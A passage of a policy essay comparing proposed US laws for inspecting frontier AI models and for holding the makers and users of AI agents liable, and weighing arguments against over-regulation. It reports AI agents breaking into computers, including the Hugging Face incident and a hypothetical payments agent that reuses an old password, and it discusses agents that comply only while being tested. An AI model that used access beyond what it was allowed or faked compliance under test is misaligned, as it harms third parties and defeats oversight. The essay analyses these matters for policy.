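At the start of December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for inspecting the most advanced models. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

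| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who inspects | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model needs | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Tests before internal or outside use, and compliance with government standards |
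| Status | Revision of a House bill from July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

None of them is law. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let an official license the organisations that assess AI companies, WLRN reports. It would also stop states from adding certain new duties for developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. As of 26 November, it noted, she had published a summary but no text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and that the revision would require audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

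The MONITOR Act is closest to a licence, though for a model rather than a worker. The SAFE AI Act is closest to bank supervision, because the inspectors would work for the government. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require the developer to keep a set level of human oversight.

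Inspecting models before internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A check just before release would have come too late. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has the same gap. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, so by then the inspectors might be examining agents quite different from those the drafters had in mind.

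Any bill this Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the sponsors reintroduce their bills, but President Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for regulation. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

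All three bills focus on the developers of advanced models, so the wholesaler would still have to supervise its own payments agent. An inspector at the developer might find that the model tends to obey instructions hidden in invoices, but only someone who looked at the wholesaler's systems would find that the company had also let the agent change suppliers' bank details.

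## Legal duties and liability for what agents do

A wholesaler that supervises its payments agent carefully may still be liable for what the agent does. Suppose the agent needs a missing invoice and the supplier's website is down. It finds an old password in an e-mail, logs in to the supplier's server and copies the invoice. It also changes a setting that takes the supplier's ordering system offline for a day, which costs the supplier $40,000. Nobody at the wholesaler asked for this or knew about it.

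If a clerk did the same, prosecutors could charge the clerk with hacking. They would find it much harder to charge anyone for what the agent did, because many offences require proof of intent. The law may not recognise an agent as capable of intent, and the wholesaler's managers intended only to get an invoice.

### The hacking law and intent

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former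 head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not consider charges under the Act as it stands.

One clause of the Act does mention recklessness. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that the clause could cover a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to the internet. However, the clause applies to someone who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to show that somebody intended the break-in.

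Mondaq also cites the 1991 *Morris* case, in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. That precedent is less helpful than it looks, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while the wholesaler set up its agent to pay bills.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first AI company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known that this could happen. Several developers have since disclosed break-ins, and OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Developers have been warned that agents sometimes break into computers, but knowing this is different from knowing that an agent is doing so now. It is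 closer to recklessness, which means consciously taking a risk that one should not take.

Prosecutors may not want to test these arguments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. That focus would exclude both the wholesaler and OpenAI.

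The supplier has a better chance in civil court. It could sue the wholesaler for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, not intent. It could also sue under the hacking law, which allows claims for losses of at least $5,000, but it would have to prove a violation, which raises the problem of intent again. The gap is therefore widest in criminal law, and legal scholars have proposed several ways to close it.

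### Giving the agent duties of its own

The most ambitious proposal, *Law-Following AI* by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, would give agents legal duties of their own and have them refuse illegal orders. No law currently applies to an agent directly. O'Keefe (2025) concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling AI systems to follow the law is therefore a bit like telling cows to. *Law-Following AI* proposes making agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights or legal personhood.

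Their reason is that an agent can read a law, work out whether an action would break it and choose another action. We blame the person for a stabbing, not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

A simpler test would be whether an agent's act would be illegal if a person did it. The test works for the supplier's server, since a clerk could have used the same password. O'Keefe objects that the comparison becomes strained when agents do things that no person could, such as copying themselves and dividing a job among the copies. The test also fails for any new law that applies only to AI.

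Courts would still need a way to judge an agent's intent. *Law-Following AI* points out that courts can't see into people's minds either, so they infer intent from what people knew, said and did. For an agent, they could look at its instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning. If the payments agent wrote that it had no permission to use the password but would try it anyway, a court could reasonably find that it meant to break in. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. For agents, legislators could avoid the question by writing offences that require no mental state.

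Under this approach, the payments agent would have broken the law, but it could not compensate the supplier or go to prison, so the law has to place duties on people as well. *Law-Following AI* suggests that a developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agents law-following, while a deployer might be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) if they are not. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had tricked them into. The main benefit would be preventing the harm, because an agent that followed the law would have stopped at the login page and asked the supplier to send the invoice.

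To illustrate its concern about government agents, the article describes a prisoner who needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. When he is rude to a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden forges the note, he can't sue it, because that law covers only a "person". He also can't sue the state if it has immunity, and he can't sue the medical staff because the AI warden deceived them.

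The example leaves out that the prisoner might be able to sue the company that built the AI warden over a defective product. Legislators could also let victims sue the state, as the article proposes for the federal government. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight, so O'Keefe and his co-authors would require agents to pass a test of how well they follow the law before they take on high-stakes government jobs. They are less certain about private companies, which might only have to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

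### Agents that only appear to comply

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that the test is the weak point. She considers the legal half of the proposal feasible because some countries already impose duties on bodies that are not legal persons. In Spain, for example, an investment fund can be sued or fined in its own name and needs a regulator's approval before it starts. An AI agent could similarly have its own pool of money to pay fines.

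Her technical objection is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A developer might therefore produce "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while someone is checking and breaks it later. A company could then use the test result to defend itself in court even though its agents were no safer. She recommends tests designed to detect this change in behaviour, along with monitoring and limits on what the agent can do once it is in use.

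Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and an agent that followed only the letter of that rule might split a $12,000 deposit in two. Congress made such splitting a crime, but it can't anticipate every loophole. An agent that followed the spirit of the law would have to judge the purpose of each rule, which brings back the disputes over values that O'Keefe and his co-authors hoped to avoid by relying on law.

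The evidence that agents can fake compliance is a good reason not to rely on a single test before deployment. It is a weaker objection to giving agents legal duties, because agents could also fake competence or honesty when tested for those. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that agents will not follow the law by default and may learn to deceive.

Agents might cause harm even if they sincerely obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are harmless one at a time but destructive together. For instance, one agent that checks a supplier's prices every second causes no trouble, but a million of them could overload the supplier's website without any of them breaking a rule written for human customers.

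### Judging conduct and ignoring intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that agents have no intentions in the human sense and that the law doesn't need to find any. Courts already decide whether a driver was careless by what a reasonable driver would have done, whatever the driver was thinking. The level of caution that courts expect is called the standard of care, and Ayres and Balkin would apply this kind of standard to the people and companies that design, maintain and use AI systems.

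In their scheme, courts would presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law now requires proof that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, a company using AI would have to show reasonable care. Where people face a stricter standard, companies using AI would face it too. For example, a trustee who uses an agent to manage a pension fund would still owe the savers the highest level of care. The principle is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with an agent.

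Ayres and Balkin also explain why intent can matter less for AI. To protect people's freedom, legislators and courts often require proof of intent. People would be afraid to speak if they could go to prison for an online message that they didn't realise others would find threatening. Software has no such freedom, so this reason for requiring intent doesn't apply to it.

In the wholesaler's case, a court would ask what a careful company would have done. Such a company might have kept old passwords out of the mailbox that the agent reads, or blocked the agent from connecting to other companies' servers. A wholesaler that did neither would probably have to pay the $40,000. If the wholesaler took both precautions and the agent got around them in a way nobody expected, the supplier might lose its case against the wholesaler and have to sue the developer over the model's design.

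This approach would be fairly easy to adopt for compensation, because courts have long applied the standard of reasonable care. It is harder to justify for crimes. The agent cannot be imprisoned, but the wholesaler's managers could be convicted and imprisoned for a careless setting when they had no idea that a crime was taking place.

What counts as reasonable is also unclear. A court judging a surgeon can ask other surgeons what they would have done, but companies have not used agents long enough to settle on good practice. The supplier's lawyers could point to published guidance, such as Singapore's framework, while the wholesaler's would probably produce records of its precautions. Mondaq advises companies to document each decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness.

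### Treating the agent as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that companies be liable for "employed algorithms" as they are for human employees. An algorithm is employed if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it.

The wholesaler would probably meet both conditions, because it decides what the agent does and which systems it can access, and it saves the cost of a clerk. The supplier would not have to prove that the wholesaler was careless, just as it would not if a clerk had made the mistake. This proposal is therefore the easiest of the proposals for victims, and it would also stop companies from reducing their liability by automating a job.

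The wholesaler could even face a criminal conviction, because US federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work partly for the company's benefit. But the prosecutor would have to show that the agent, treated as an employee, intended to break in. O'Keefe points out a similar difficulty in civil cases. An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was legally wrong, and an agent with no legal duties can't commit a legal wrong. Courts could treat the agent as if it were a person, or legislators could give agents real duties. Diamantis's rule may therefore need O'Keefe's, at least for agents that do things no employee could.

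The control test causes another problem. The developer trained the model and earns money from it, so the supplier might claim that the agent "worked" for the developer too. The two companies would then dispute who had more control and, as Kolt warned, each would have a reason to keep less control. In a later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) set out criteria for rules that make one party pay for harm caused by an algorithm, including good outcomes for victims and realistic prospects of adoption, and concluded that most of the available liability models fail them.

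### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would change the test for hacking by agents. The bill treats operators, who run agents, differently from developers, who build them. The table applies MeriTalk's summary of the bill to the supplier's server.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| When liable | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |
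| In the example | The wholesaler knew it was running the agent, so the dispute would be about recklessness | The developer had probably tested the model's hacking ability, so the dispute would be about its safeguards |

Both tests avoid the main obstacle in present law, which is having to prove that someone at the company knew about the break-in. The developer's test is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose, and after the incidents of 2026 few developers of advanced models could deny having reason to know. The operator's test is less clear, because one can't tell from the summary whether the agent or the operator has to be reckless. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described his plan as making users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, the operator has to be reckless, so a wholesaler that had taken sensible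 precautions would not be liable.

Developers could face criminal charges and civil claims. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general go to court to stop an operator or developer from committing a hacking offence, possibly before any damage is done.

The bill had not become law by early December, and it faces the same January deadline as the inspection bills. Hawley also differs from most Republicans on his subcommittee, who put more weight on competing with China (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Some kind of liability law may become more likely under the next Congress. House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), while Republicans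 complain that the government doesn't enforce the laws it has.

Because the bill covers only hacking, it would not help a supplier whose money the agent sent to the wrong account. Two other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The supplier would be a third party because it never agreed to deal with the developer.

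### Loyalty to the user and contracts against the customer

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted the *AI AGENT Act*, which describes a duty of loyalty that agents would owe their users and a Federal Trade Commission register of trusted agents. The bill is mainly about competition. It would give registered agents secure access to large online platforms so that users could choose among agents and switch between them.

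FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes a bill that would require the companies that provide these agents to act as a prudent person would. They could not exploit a user's financial accounts for their own benefit, sell the user's data, or pass authority to other agents without specific consent. They would also have to keep real-time records that the user can review. These duties resemble those of a lawyer or financial adviser, and a contract could not remove them.

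Loyalty alone would not have protected the supplier. The payments agent was serving the wholesaler when it used the old password, and an agent that cared only about its user might do the same. O'Keefe and his co-authors fear this kind of "AI henchman". Warner's draft partly addresses the problem by letting platforms block an agent that repeatedly enables malicious activity, but that would not protect the first victim.

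The ban on waiving duties by contract matters because at least one large AI provider is moving risk to its customers. Dickinson Wright reports that the provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wholesaler might then have to pay the supplier with no way to recover the money from the provider, even if the fault was in the model. The supplier never signed the terms, so they don't bind it, and it could still sue the provider directly.

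Terms like these leave the risk with the company that can do less about it. The wholesaler can limit the agent's access, but only the developer can retrain the model. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small wholesaler probably has to accept the terms it is offered or do without the agent.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may decide some of these questions before Congress does. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group claims that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious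 but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

State hacking laws also generally require knowing or intentional conduct, so OpenAI can argue that nobody there chose the break-in. The nonprofit also relies on California's unfair competition law, which may give it another way to win. If the court grants the order the nonprofit wants, another break-in by OpenAI's agents could put the company in contempt of court, and OpenAI would find it harder to call that break-in a surprise.

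Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that also concerns children's use of ChatGPT. According to Dickinson Wright, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. This would be close to a requirement for prior approval. A judge could impose it on OpenAI but would have no staff to check the safeguards, and the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

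### Liability compared with approval beforehand

Liability doesn't require anyone to predict what agents will do. Roll Call quotes Ohm's view that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Air Canada's customer won compensation under ordinary negligence rules that weren't written for chatbots. Liability also needs no new regulator, and companies whose agents cause no harm pay only for their own precautions.

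Prior approval costs every company money, whether or not its agent is dangerous. Suppose 10,000 companies want to use payment agents and approval costs each of them $20,000, or $200 million in total. If 1% of the agents, or 100, would each cause $40,000 of damage, the total damage would be $4 million, and approval would be a waste of money. But if each of those 100 agents would cause $10 million of damage, the total would be $1 billion. Approval that prevented half of that damage would save $500 million, more than twice its cost.

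Liability also fails if victims don't know that they have a claim. When Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of them had not noticed, according to Mondaq. If only one victim in three ever finds out, a company can expect to pay for only a third of the harm it causes. To give it the right incentive, courts would have to increase the damages:

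*damages = harm ÷ chance that the victim finds out and wins*

If only one in three victims sued, a court would have to award $120,000 for the supplier's $40,000 loss to make the expected payment equal the harm. US courts sometimes award more than the harm, but usually to punish bad conduct rather than to make up for victims who never sued. A duty to report break-ins would help more directly by raising the chance that victims find out.

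Victims who do find out may struggle to prove carelessness, because the evidence is in the developer's records. Ohm therefore recommends strict liability for AI developers. In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared AI companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. US law generally makes a tiger's owner pay for injuries even if the cage was locked. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had put safeguards in place. That could be unfair if a customer had removed the safeguards or told the agent to break in.

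Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, and it doesn't remove governments' legal immunity. Lawsuits also take years. Requiring approval can stop a dangerous agent before it starts work, but approval may offer little protection if the agent behaves differently in testing than in use, or if the developer changes the model soon afterward.

Regulators can combine prior approval with liability. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of driving, where people need a licence and can still be sued after a crash. Liability could be enough for the wholesaler's agent, because its accidents are mostly small and the victims usually notice missing money. An AI prison warden is a much better candidate for prior approval, since the harm can be permanent and the state may be immune from lawsuits. So is a model that can break into thousands of companies, because the damage could exceed even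 a large developer's assets.

Compulsory insurance could combine some of the effects of liability and regulation. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a panel at the Congressional Internet Caucus discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires operators of US nuclear reactors to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, in return for a cap on their liability. An insurer would have a reason to inspect an agent before covering it and to charge more for a risky one, much as a regulator might refuse to approve it. But insurers rely on most customers not having accidents in the same year, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week.

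## The objection that such oversight would be over-regulation

Insurance, inspection and approval cost money even if an agent never does any harm. Premise 4 of the argument for comparable oversight was that equivalent checks are feasible and worth their cost. People who call such oversight over-regulation, including some leaders of governments and AI companies, mostly deny that the checks are worth their cost.

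In March 2026 the White House published four pages of recommendations for a national AI law, which Tree of Woe (2026) describes in *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*. Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) calls the White House's approach light-touch, but complains that by May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, says President Trump thinks no regulation is needed, and considers him a fool for it. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that he favoured a "lighter touch" and that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

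The objection is really several claims, and some are much better than others.

### Checks at human pace

People who warn against over-regulation usually cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865. It required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle, and it limited vehicles to 4 mph on country roads and 2 mph in towns. Owners gained little from having an engine because they could go no faster than walking pace.

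If a person had to check everything an AI agent did, a company could lose the benefit of using the agent. Suppose the agent prepares 2,400 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 80 hours, so the company would need ten people working eight-hour days, who could make the payments themselves.

Delay is a good argument against having a person review every action, and approval fatigue makes that argument stronger. But a limit on a broker's orders takes a fraction of a second to apply. A test before launch delays the agent once, and an audit of last month's payments doesn't delay it at all.

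Parliament also kept regulating cars as they got faster. It raised the speed limit for light vehicles to 14 mph in 1896. In 1903 it raised the limit again, to 20 mph, and introduced driving licences and number plates, which gave the police a way to trace drivers afterwards.

### Approval and the large companies

Suppose approval costs $2 million for each agent. A developer with a million customers pays $2 per customer, while one with 5,000 customers pays $400. The large developer can also afford lawyers who know the regulator.

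Critics on the right and the left worry that established companies would shape the rules in their own favor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) suggests that he wants them because his company can shape them better than a new competitor could. Noah, writing in the left-leaning *New Republic*, also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an editorial in Ohio's *Vindicator*, cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which came under the airlines' control and in 40 years never approved a new long-distance carrier.

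We can't conclude much from Amodei's motives, since large companies also lobby for fewer rules. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) includes a photograph of Altman and three other technology executives at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where they hoped to remove rules they thought held back their growth.

The airline precedent is more useful because US airlines faced two kinds of approval. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline on a route, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. A separate agency judged whether an airline was safe. Congress ended the first kind of approval in 1978 and kept the second, and new airlines entered the market. A regulator of AI agents should ask whether an agent is safe enough for its job, and never whether the market needs another one.

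The regulator could reduce the $2 million cost of testing for small companies by testing a widely used model once and letting those that build on it rely on the results. They would then pay only to test what they have added. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a three-person company's agent can empty a bank account just as a large company's can.

Supporters of licensing have another reason to take this claim seriously. If only two or three developers can afford approval, more companies will depend on each approved model, so a fault in any one model will do more damage.

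### Whether existing law is enough

Fraud, hacking and theft are already illegal. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that if an AI system commits any of these crimes, the government should enforce existing laws and add narrow rules where they fall short. He is opposing a proposed ban on the most capable AI, but his argument also applies to licensing. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, would rely on strict liability.

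*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article that defends "doing less", gives the more developed version of this objection. It argues that people forecast technology badly, so legislators who act early will often regulate the wrong thing. It adds that early laws invite biased enforcement and capture by the industry. Because judges decide real disputes one at a time, they can adapt the law without anyone having to predict the future.

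Existing law worked for Air Canada's customer even though the software was new, but the hacking law's requirement of intent shows that enforcing existing laws can fail. Raus's exception for narrow rules would also have to cover companies that can't pay for the harm they cause and victims who never learn of it, and together those gaps are not so narrow.

Courts also usually act after the damage is done. According to the Los Angeles Times, gold miners in California blasted hillsides away with jets of water and had devastated the Sacramento Valley by the time a court order effectively stopped them in 1884. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

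The point about forecasting counts against detailed rules for a particular design of agent, because such rules may be obsolete before they take effect. It counts much less against requiring a company to keep a log and to be able to switch its agent off, because those duties make sense however the technology develops.

### Rules modelled on people

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and Daniel Solow, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, made a different complaint in The Hill in August 2026. According to *ИИ — не человек*, Mosregtoday's Russian summary of their article, they think the main mistake is to treat AI as a being with human intentions, consciousness and moral responsibility. They would focus regulation on what a system can do, which data and tools it can access, how independently it acts, where it is vulnerable and who is responsible for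 launching it. They also fear that badly designed restrictions would delay useful work in medicine.

Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, argues that AI researchers encourage panic about out-of-control machines when they describe a model as "cheating", and that this panic then influences policy. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* similarly recommends that governments address a technology's effects rather than broad fears about it, but it also says that good regulation was crucial in limiting the harm from earlier inventions.

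All this is a strong objection to the *same rules* reading of comparable oversight. Rules written for people can be useless for agents, as oaths are, and can also block a safe machine just because they assume a person. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, wants federal agencies to search their regulations for such assumptions and replace them with performance standards, which is close to the *same result* reading.

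The objection barely weakens the other two readings. Jacobson and Solow's list is close to what an employer decides about a new accounts clerk, who also needs suitable skills, access to certain systems, a set amount of independence and a named manager. An employer can go through that list for an agent without believing it has a mind. A standard of performance also needs a benchmark, which for most office work can only come from people.

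### Work that moves abroad

Strict regulation may drive AI work out of a country without removing the risk. Townhall argues that American guardrails won't stop developers in China, and Raus makes the same point about a ban. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer warned Congress that states were adopting heavy, European-style rules that hurt small businesses and the country's competitiveness.

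Companies do sometimes move to avoid rules. In December 2016 California withdrew the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber took its cars to Arizona, which had few rules. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there, and the governor suspended the tests. California lost Uber's testing for a while, but its stricter rules did not keep the industry away for good, since Waymo now carries passengers in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

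How easily a company can escape a rule depends on where the rule applies. A developer can avoid limits on training by training its model in another country, but moving its office doesn't exempt it from Utah's rules on prescribing to patients in Utah. Foreign carmakers likewise have to meet American crash standards for the cars they sell in America. Most of the checks in the clerk's manual also apply where the agent is used, because they concern access to a particular company's money and records. The claim is therefore much stronger against the bills that would inspect and block advanced models than against rules for the companies that use agents.

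A harsh enough rule might also stop work altogether rather than move it elsewhere. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects to a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would require developers to give the Energy Department details of their most advanced models before release. By Reason's account, the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous. Few investors would fund a model that the government might take because it was too capable.

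### What licensing has done for workers and customers

Economists have studied the licensing of people for decades, and much of what they have found supports the critics.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared the same occupations across states with different licensing rules, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but neighbouring Wisconsin doesn't. Going from no licensed workers to all licensed workers in an occupation raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%.

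They then estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%, with a margin of error that puts the loss between roughly 1% and 22%. Workers bore about 70% of the loss. Their higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers valued licensed workers more, but not quite enough to offset the higher prices.

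The result applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. For occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, Kleiner and Soltas's projections suggest that licensing does more good than harm. Their analysis also leaves out harm to third parties, which is a large omission for an agent that might break into a supplier's server.

Customers' own judgements don't seem to support licensing either. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests on a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The website took a few days to verify each licence before showing customers a badge, so the researchers could compare the same worker's success just before and just after the badge appeared. They found that the badge made no detectable difference, but a worker's first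 review did.

They also compared states with stricter and looser rules. The typical difference was like that between Oregon's pest controllers, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and Rhode Island's plumbers, who also need five years' experience. Rules stricter by that much were associated with prices about 3% higher, but not with better ratings or with customers being more willing to use the website again. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, which used 21 million observations from a similar marketplace, found that licensing caused tradespeople to accept a 25% smaller share of sales leads on average.

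Ratings can miss problems that are rare or slow to appear, as Farronato and colleagues acknowledge. A customer may not learn for years that a roofer ignored basic safety, and even a million requests may contain too few disasters to measure. Reviews of an AI agent would have the same weakness.

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. In 1900 most US states let anyone work as a midwife. Over the next 40 years, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence, at different times. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences in timing to estimate that licensing cut deaths among mothers by 7–8%. Around 700 mothers died for every 100,000 births at the time, so this was about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. The laws had no similar link to deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus unrelated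 to childbirth, so a general improvement in hygiene is an unlikely explanation.

The laws did not noticeably reduce the number of professional midwives, though the census missed many untrained women who helped their neighbours. Many of the requirements were also light. In some states a midwife needed only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer on cleanliness and when to call a doctor. But the effect seems to have been larger in states that required graduation from a recognised school.

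The campaign behind these laws was partly an attempt by doctors to get rid of competitors. Many doctors wanted to abolish midwives, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Licensing can evidently save lives even when some of its supporters want it for bad reasons.

A licence can also open a market. Using data on US births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of any effect on health. Utah's agreement with Doctronic similarly permitted work that the state's rules would otherwise have forbidden.

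These results don't carry over directly to software. The loss that Kleiner and Soltas found comes largely from the time every new worker must spend on training, which they estimate averages more than a year. A developer can put one agent through an exam and run any number of copies. If the exam costs $5 million and the copies do 50 million tasks, the exam adds 10 cents to each task. Licensing also wouldn't make approved agents scarce, as it does dental assistants. The remaining drawbacks are delay and fewer developers, which critics have already named, and repeated testing if the developer keeps changing the model.

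Judging by the midwives' case, a licence is most likely to be worth those costs where errors can kill, the work has been unregulated, and officials already know of simple precautions that workers are not taking. The first two conditions hold for some uses of agents, but the third is less certain. Spending caps and separate logins may prove as useful for agents as clean hands were for midwives, but nobody has shown this yet.

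### The price of a six-month delay

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on what people lose by waiting and what the delay prevents. Suppose an AI service is worth $10 a month to each of 200,000 people, over and above whatever they use now. An approval process that holds it up for six months costs them:

*200,000 people × $10 × 6 months = $12 million*

Suppose the service could fail in a way that does $1 billion of damage. The delay's $12 million cost is 1.2% of that, so the delay is worth it if the testing lowers the chance of that failure by more than 1.2 percentage points, for example from 3% to 1.5%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller failures and for a two-week delay, leaving out the cost of the tests.

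| Damage if the service fails | Cut in the chance of failure that justifies six months | Cut that justifies two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.2 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| $100 million | 12 points | 1 point |
| $10 million | Never worth it | 10 points |
| $500,000 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

An agent that writes meeting minutes probably belongs in the bottom row. Even if it were certain to fail and testing were certain to prevent the failure, a two-week delay would cost $1 million to save $500,000. Critics are right that requiring approval for agents like this would be wasteful.

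The top row is hard to use when estimates of the risk vary widely. If experts put the chance of a $1 billion failure somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, and think testing would halve it, the delay prevents between $2.5 million and $25 million of expected damage. The delay's $12 million cost falls within that range, so the calculation doesn't show whether waiting is worthwhile. It also counts every dollar equally, although waiting costs each customer $60, which few would notice, while the failure might bankrupt some of them. However, waiting can also lead to deaths, as the RAND study of driverless cars showed.

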